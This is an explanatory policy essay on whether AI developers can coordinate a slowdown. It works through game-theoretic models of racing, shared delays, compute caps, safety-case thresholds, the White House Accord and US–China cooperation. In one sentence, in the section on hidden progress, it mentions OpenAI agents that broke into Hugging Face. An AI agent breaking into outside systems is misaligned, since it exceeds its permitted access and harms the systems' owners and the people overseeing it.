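A firm's incentive to wait depends heavily on how much of the harm it would have to pay for. In the 15.5% example, a firm whose rival deploys expects $2.5 billion from waiting and $1.5 billion from deploying at the same time. If a disaster cost the firm $30 billion instead of $90 billion, deploying would be worth $6.1 billion and waiting would still be worth $2.5 billion. Since some of the harm from AI incidents falls on outsiders, real developers probably have less reason to wait than the $90 billion case suggests.

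The size of the first firm's advantage is uncertain too. Choi and colleagues expect it to come from users' data, the cost of switching products and the use of better models in research. They also cite work suggesting that data give less of an advantage when rivals can obtain the same data or when learning soon levels off.

The model's most optimistic assumptions are that one period of use reveals whether a system is safe and that a firm can then withdraw it without further harm. This may be roughly true of a product that gives bad advice, but a company can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. In an irreversible disaster, the firm that waited might suffer along with everyone else.

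## What changes when every developer bears the same delay

A developer that waits six weeks falls six weeks behind its rivals unless they wait six weeks too. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, uses this to explain why companies that say they want a slowdown don't start one. Each week a company holds back, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers.

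In the earlier model of a level race for a $100 billion prize, a developer that waits six weeks alone loses $19 billion. If its rival waits too, each developer's chance of winning stays at 50% and the winner collects the prize six weeks later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that costs each developer about $190 million, a hundredth as much. A $1 billion safeguard costs a developer $1 billion whether or not its rival buys one. Agreement therefore matters far more for measures that cause delay than for those with a fixed cost. It can also lead a developer that would otherwise choose the safeguard to prefer the six-week wait, since the shared wait costs less.

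A shared delay probably costs a company with large fixed bills more than $190 million. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to $4.8 billion every six weeks. The company can use the machines to serve customers during a delay, so only part of this sum is at risk.

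Competitors also cannot safely make such an agreement in private. Gan notes that even regular meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement to delay products looks more suspicious.

### Discounting, shared danger and the contest

Gan separates three reasons why a lab might refuse to wait. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. A month of delay can reduce the danger, because safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime. Gan calculates how large the reduction must be before a racing lab accepts the month. With N labs, it is

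Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, π at 50% and κ at 7.5% a month. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Formula | Size | Does a common rule remove it? |
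|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting: earnings come later | r | 0.25% | No |
| Shared hazard: one lab's delay lowers only its own third of the danger | (N − 1)r | 0.50% | Yes |
| Contest: rivals become likelier to win the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% | Yes |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3%, but labs under a common rule would accept it for a reduction of 0.25%. Cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. The contest accounts for 94% of the difference between the two figures. A common rule removes the contest because all the labs arrive together, and it removes the shared-hazard part of the difference because the delay lowers the danger from all three labs at once.

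The 7.5% rests on an assumption, since Gan chose κ to match an assumed racing speed, with half of each lab's compute in research. With these values, the racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The best common rule stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6%, but it leaves only 0.06% of compute for capability research. If the rule may add no more than 12 months, the probability falls only to 47%. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between 75% and 6% if Gan removes it first and 39% if Gan removes the shared-hazard problem first, for an average of 65%. If the labs start with a 25% probability of catastrophe, the average falls to 44%, so the contest then accounts for less than half of the gap.

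If one lab acting alone cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of the one achieved under the common rule.

All these benefits depend on the labs learning something about safety while they wait. Without that learning, a slower pace only exposes the world to each level of danger for longer, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

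### Outsiders and unequal delays

A shared delay preserves the competitive order only among the developers it covers. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. A US federal law could cover both companies but not bind developers in China.

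Many opponents of a slowdown argue that it would help China. The objection has some force against a long delay. By Lifland's estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would set American developers back two to five months. Suppose the American leader is expected to finish seven months ahead of an independent Chinese rival, with a standard deviation of three months. A two-month delay would lower its chance of finishing first from 99% to 95%, and a four-month delay would lower it to 84%. The drop may be smaller in practice because, as ChinaTalk argues, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

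Even developers covered by the same rule may lose different amounts of time. Suppose a law makes developers wait 60 days before using any model that advances the frontier. The leader finishes such a model and waits. Two months later a follower finishes an equally good one. It no longer advances the frontier, so the follower can use it for research immediately, and the leader loses its two-month advantage in research. A law could avoid this by applying the wait to each company's own best model, but it would then also slow companies that pose less immediate danger.

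The effect of a shared delay also depends on when it starts. A ban on new training runs sets back a company about to begin one much more than a company that has just finished one. A delay of the same length for every company can therefore still change which ones are ahead, and companies that expect to lose ground will probably resist it.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and cannot react to a rival that cheats, so a voluntary pledge to slow down never holds. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, two firms can change speed at any time. Outside research raises a safety threshold at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk until either firm goes above the threshold, after which a disaster may end both firms' profits. Firms pace the frontier when they advance exactly as fast as the threshold.

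Whether pacing can last depends on the risk from racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an effective hazard λ. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot last.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
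- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but the strategy of always racing no longer pays.

When the hazard is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so a binding agreement to pace would reduce their profits. A government might still want one, because the firms in the model ignore the harm a disaster does to everyone else. In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but each needs to know that the other will pace too. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race for good if either one speeds up.

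That threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. Suppose a rival sees a model only on release, a time L after the firm develops it. A firm that cheats can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing survives only if L is short enough. The table gives the limit on L, calculated from the paper's formula for a constant hazard. The calculation uses the rates from one of the paper's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), treated as rates per year.

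| Hazard above the safety threshold, per year | Chance of disaster within a year | Longest hidden period that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | None |
| 0.6 | 45% | 1.1 months |
| 0.7 | 50% | 2.4 months |
| 0.9 | 59% | 7.3 months |
| 1.1 | 67% | Any |

Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because a developer that cheats exposes its own profits to disaster as well as its rival's. The exact limits on how long cheating can stay hidden mean little, because they assume a discount rate of 300% a year, which is far too high for a real company. At 150%, the limit for a hazard of 0.7 rises from 2.4 to 5.6 months. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months, which is between those two limits, so a hidden period of that length might or might not undermine an agreement, depending on the discount rate.

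Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the hidden period. To do so, the evaluators would have to tell rivals or a regulator promptly when a company accelerated, which goes beyond judging whether its safeguards work. In the model, hidden systems are harmless until release, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. If hidden progress is dangerous in itself, cheating is less attractive than it appears in the table.

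### Carlsmith on a race that neither side wants

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, suggests in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. People often compare the race instead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

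In his example, humanity faces a 50% risk of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose your country assigns a value of 100 to a world it leads, 50 to a world its competitor leads and 75 to a world neither dominates. If the competitor holds back, holding back is worth 67.5 to your country and rushing is worth 50. If the competitor rushes, holding back is worth 20 and rushing is worth 35, assuming each side is equally likely to finish first. Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Carlsmith warns that confidently predicting the other side will defect can be self-fulfilling.

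The comparison fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because it will rush regardless. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

Carlsmith also explains why restraint by a single developer is rarely enough. A developer that "burns a lead" gains only as much time as its lead allows. One that drops out of the race can still do useful safety research, but the remaining developers continue to create the risk. He is comparatively optimistic about national regulation, because governments already solve coordination problems between companies. No comparable authority exists over countries, and he worries that creating one could concentrate power dangerously.

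### Waiting periods, compute caps and safety cases

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period that would work like Anthropic's 14-day wait but last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. He wants to separate routine automation, such as using AI to write data-filtering code, from AI that builds its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The developer would lose research time but could still sell the new model and use all its machines for other work.

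A cap on research compute slows development continuously. Halving a developer's research compute would make 12 months of progress take roughly 17 to 21 months, by the earlier calculations. But the developer could use the freed chips to serve customers, so its revenue might rise at first. The form of the cap determines who loses most. Suppose one developer uses 400,000 chips for research and another uses 200,000. A limit of 200,000 each would halve the first developer's research compute and leave the second's unchanged, while requiring both to halve their research compute would keep the ratio between them at two to one.

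Under a threshold rule, a developer whose model reaches a certain capability may not go further until it presents an adequate safety case. A developer that has prepared well loses little beyond what it takes to write the case and have it reviewed, while one that cannot make the case may have to stop indefinitely. The rule therefore delays some developers more than others. It rewards early spending on safety, because that spending now saves time, but it also makes the order of the race depend on the reviewers' judgement.

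| Instrument | Delay | Money and compute | Who probably loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Recurs with each new model | Little direct cost | Developers that rely most on their newest models for research |
| Cap on research compute | Continuous | Frees chips for customers | The largest developers if the cap is absolute |
| Safety-case threshold | From almost nothing to indefinite | Safety work and outside review | Developers with the weakest safety case |

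Amodei also supports thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists among his proposals safety standards that companies must meet before advancing their models further. He argues more broadly that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so developers should slow down enough to make good choices without stopping.

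The AI Futures Project prefers compute caps to thresholds. Lifland supports a related proposal to let the government block dangerous models, but he expects contested judgements to be unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. Thresholds present the same difficulty. A compute cap requires fewer such judgements because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can estimate the chance of losing control of a model, though they would still have to decide which work counts as capability research.

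The group also doubts that thresholds would reduce risk enough. In the group's worked example, which Gan uses, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are the group's judgements, so they help explain its preference but are weak evidence for it. Lifland also favours waiting periods but would make them longer than 90 days.

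The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends first defining when automated AI research becomes severely risky. Beyond that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This is closer to redirecting spending than to pausing, but it would still slow frontier progress. If every company moved a fifth of its research compute, a year's progress would take about 13 to 14 months. The companies would still get useful work from the redirected compute, and their competitive ranking would change little if they all moved the same share.

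Fist and colleagues are not certain that such a slowdown would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger proved small, such as more transparency and better ways to verify an agreement. Their criteria include not systematically disadvantaging cautious labs and countries, which a voluntary delay usually does.

### Controls and auditors in the White House Accord

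On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on dangerous capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

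Complying with it therefore takes money and staff, and takes time only if an audit finds something that a company decides to fix before continuing. This is consistent with rivals agreeing to fixed costs more readily than to delays. But the companies were not the only parties involved, and Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown two weeks earlier, so the signatories might have left out a speed limit even if they all wanted one.

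In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from moving faster. But if every lab raises the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs undo part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, because progress has become less dangerous. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4.1%. Gan does not model the audits themselves, which might reveal problems that a lab would otherwise miss.

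### Would a shared delay protect large companies?

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier labs, which have large legal teams, would let them write the rules and shut others out. A shared delay does have this weakness, since it preserves the existing order of developers and so favors whoever is ahead.

The FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, partly answers this objection. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that the bill would require continuous assessment by licensed outside organisations only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. The newsletter nevertheless warns that there could be too few assessors. If only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, for example,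 a requirement that looks like a fee would become a long delay. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office examine the assessor market every year, which might reveal a shortage but would not increase the number of assessors.

Concern about large companies is also a reason to impose the delay through a rule that exempts small developers rather than through a private agreement among the leaders. But an exempt developer might catch up while the leaders wait, and it might do so quickly if it had enough chips and stolen model weights.

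### Does a slowdown need China?

Lifland argues that a national slowdown would not provide enough time to make the risk very small, which he thinks will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the lead allowed. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's preferred plan, in which the two countries pause frontier research together for a couple of years and check that neither cheats. Its columnist finds the plan thoughtful but doubts that world leaders would cooperate so well.

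They had shown little sign of it by September 2026. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking cooperation on safety. Critics in Washington fear that a slowdown would give China the lead.

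Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty would fail even if both sides signed it, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. It credits most of the restraint to American power and security guarantees. But four new nuclear powers in over half a century is arguably few, and a treaty that slowed AI for even a few years could still be useful. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some means of enforcement. Improvements to algorithms would be harder to detect.

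Carlsmith takes a more cautious view than the AI Futures Project. He wants governments to "build the brakes" so that they can slow development if the evidence warrants it, and he thinks even a short period of restraint could help. But he accepts that some forms of restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian governments gain ground, and that these harms might outweigh the benefit even while AI still poses serious danger. He also opposes abandoning technical safety work to campaign for a slowdown, since the extra time is valuable largely for the safety work people can do in it.

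If every country joined a pause, it would remove Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also opposes a pause because it would postpone great benefits and because he believes companies can build AI safely, and those objections would remain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes that he would not.
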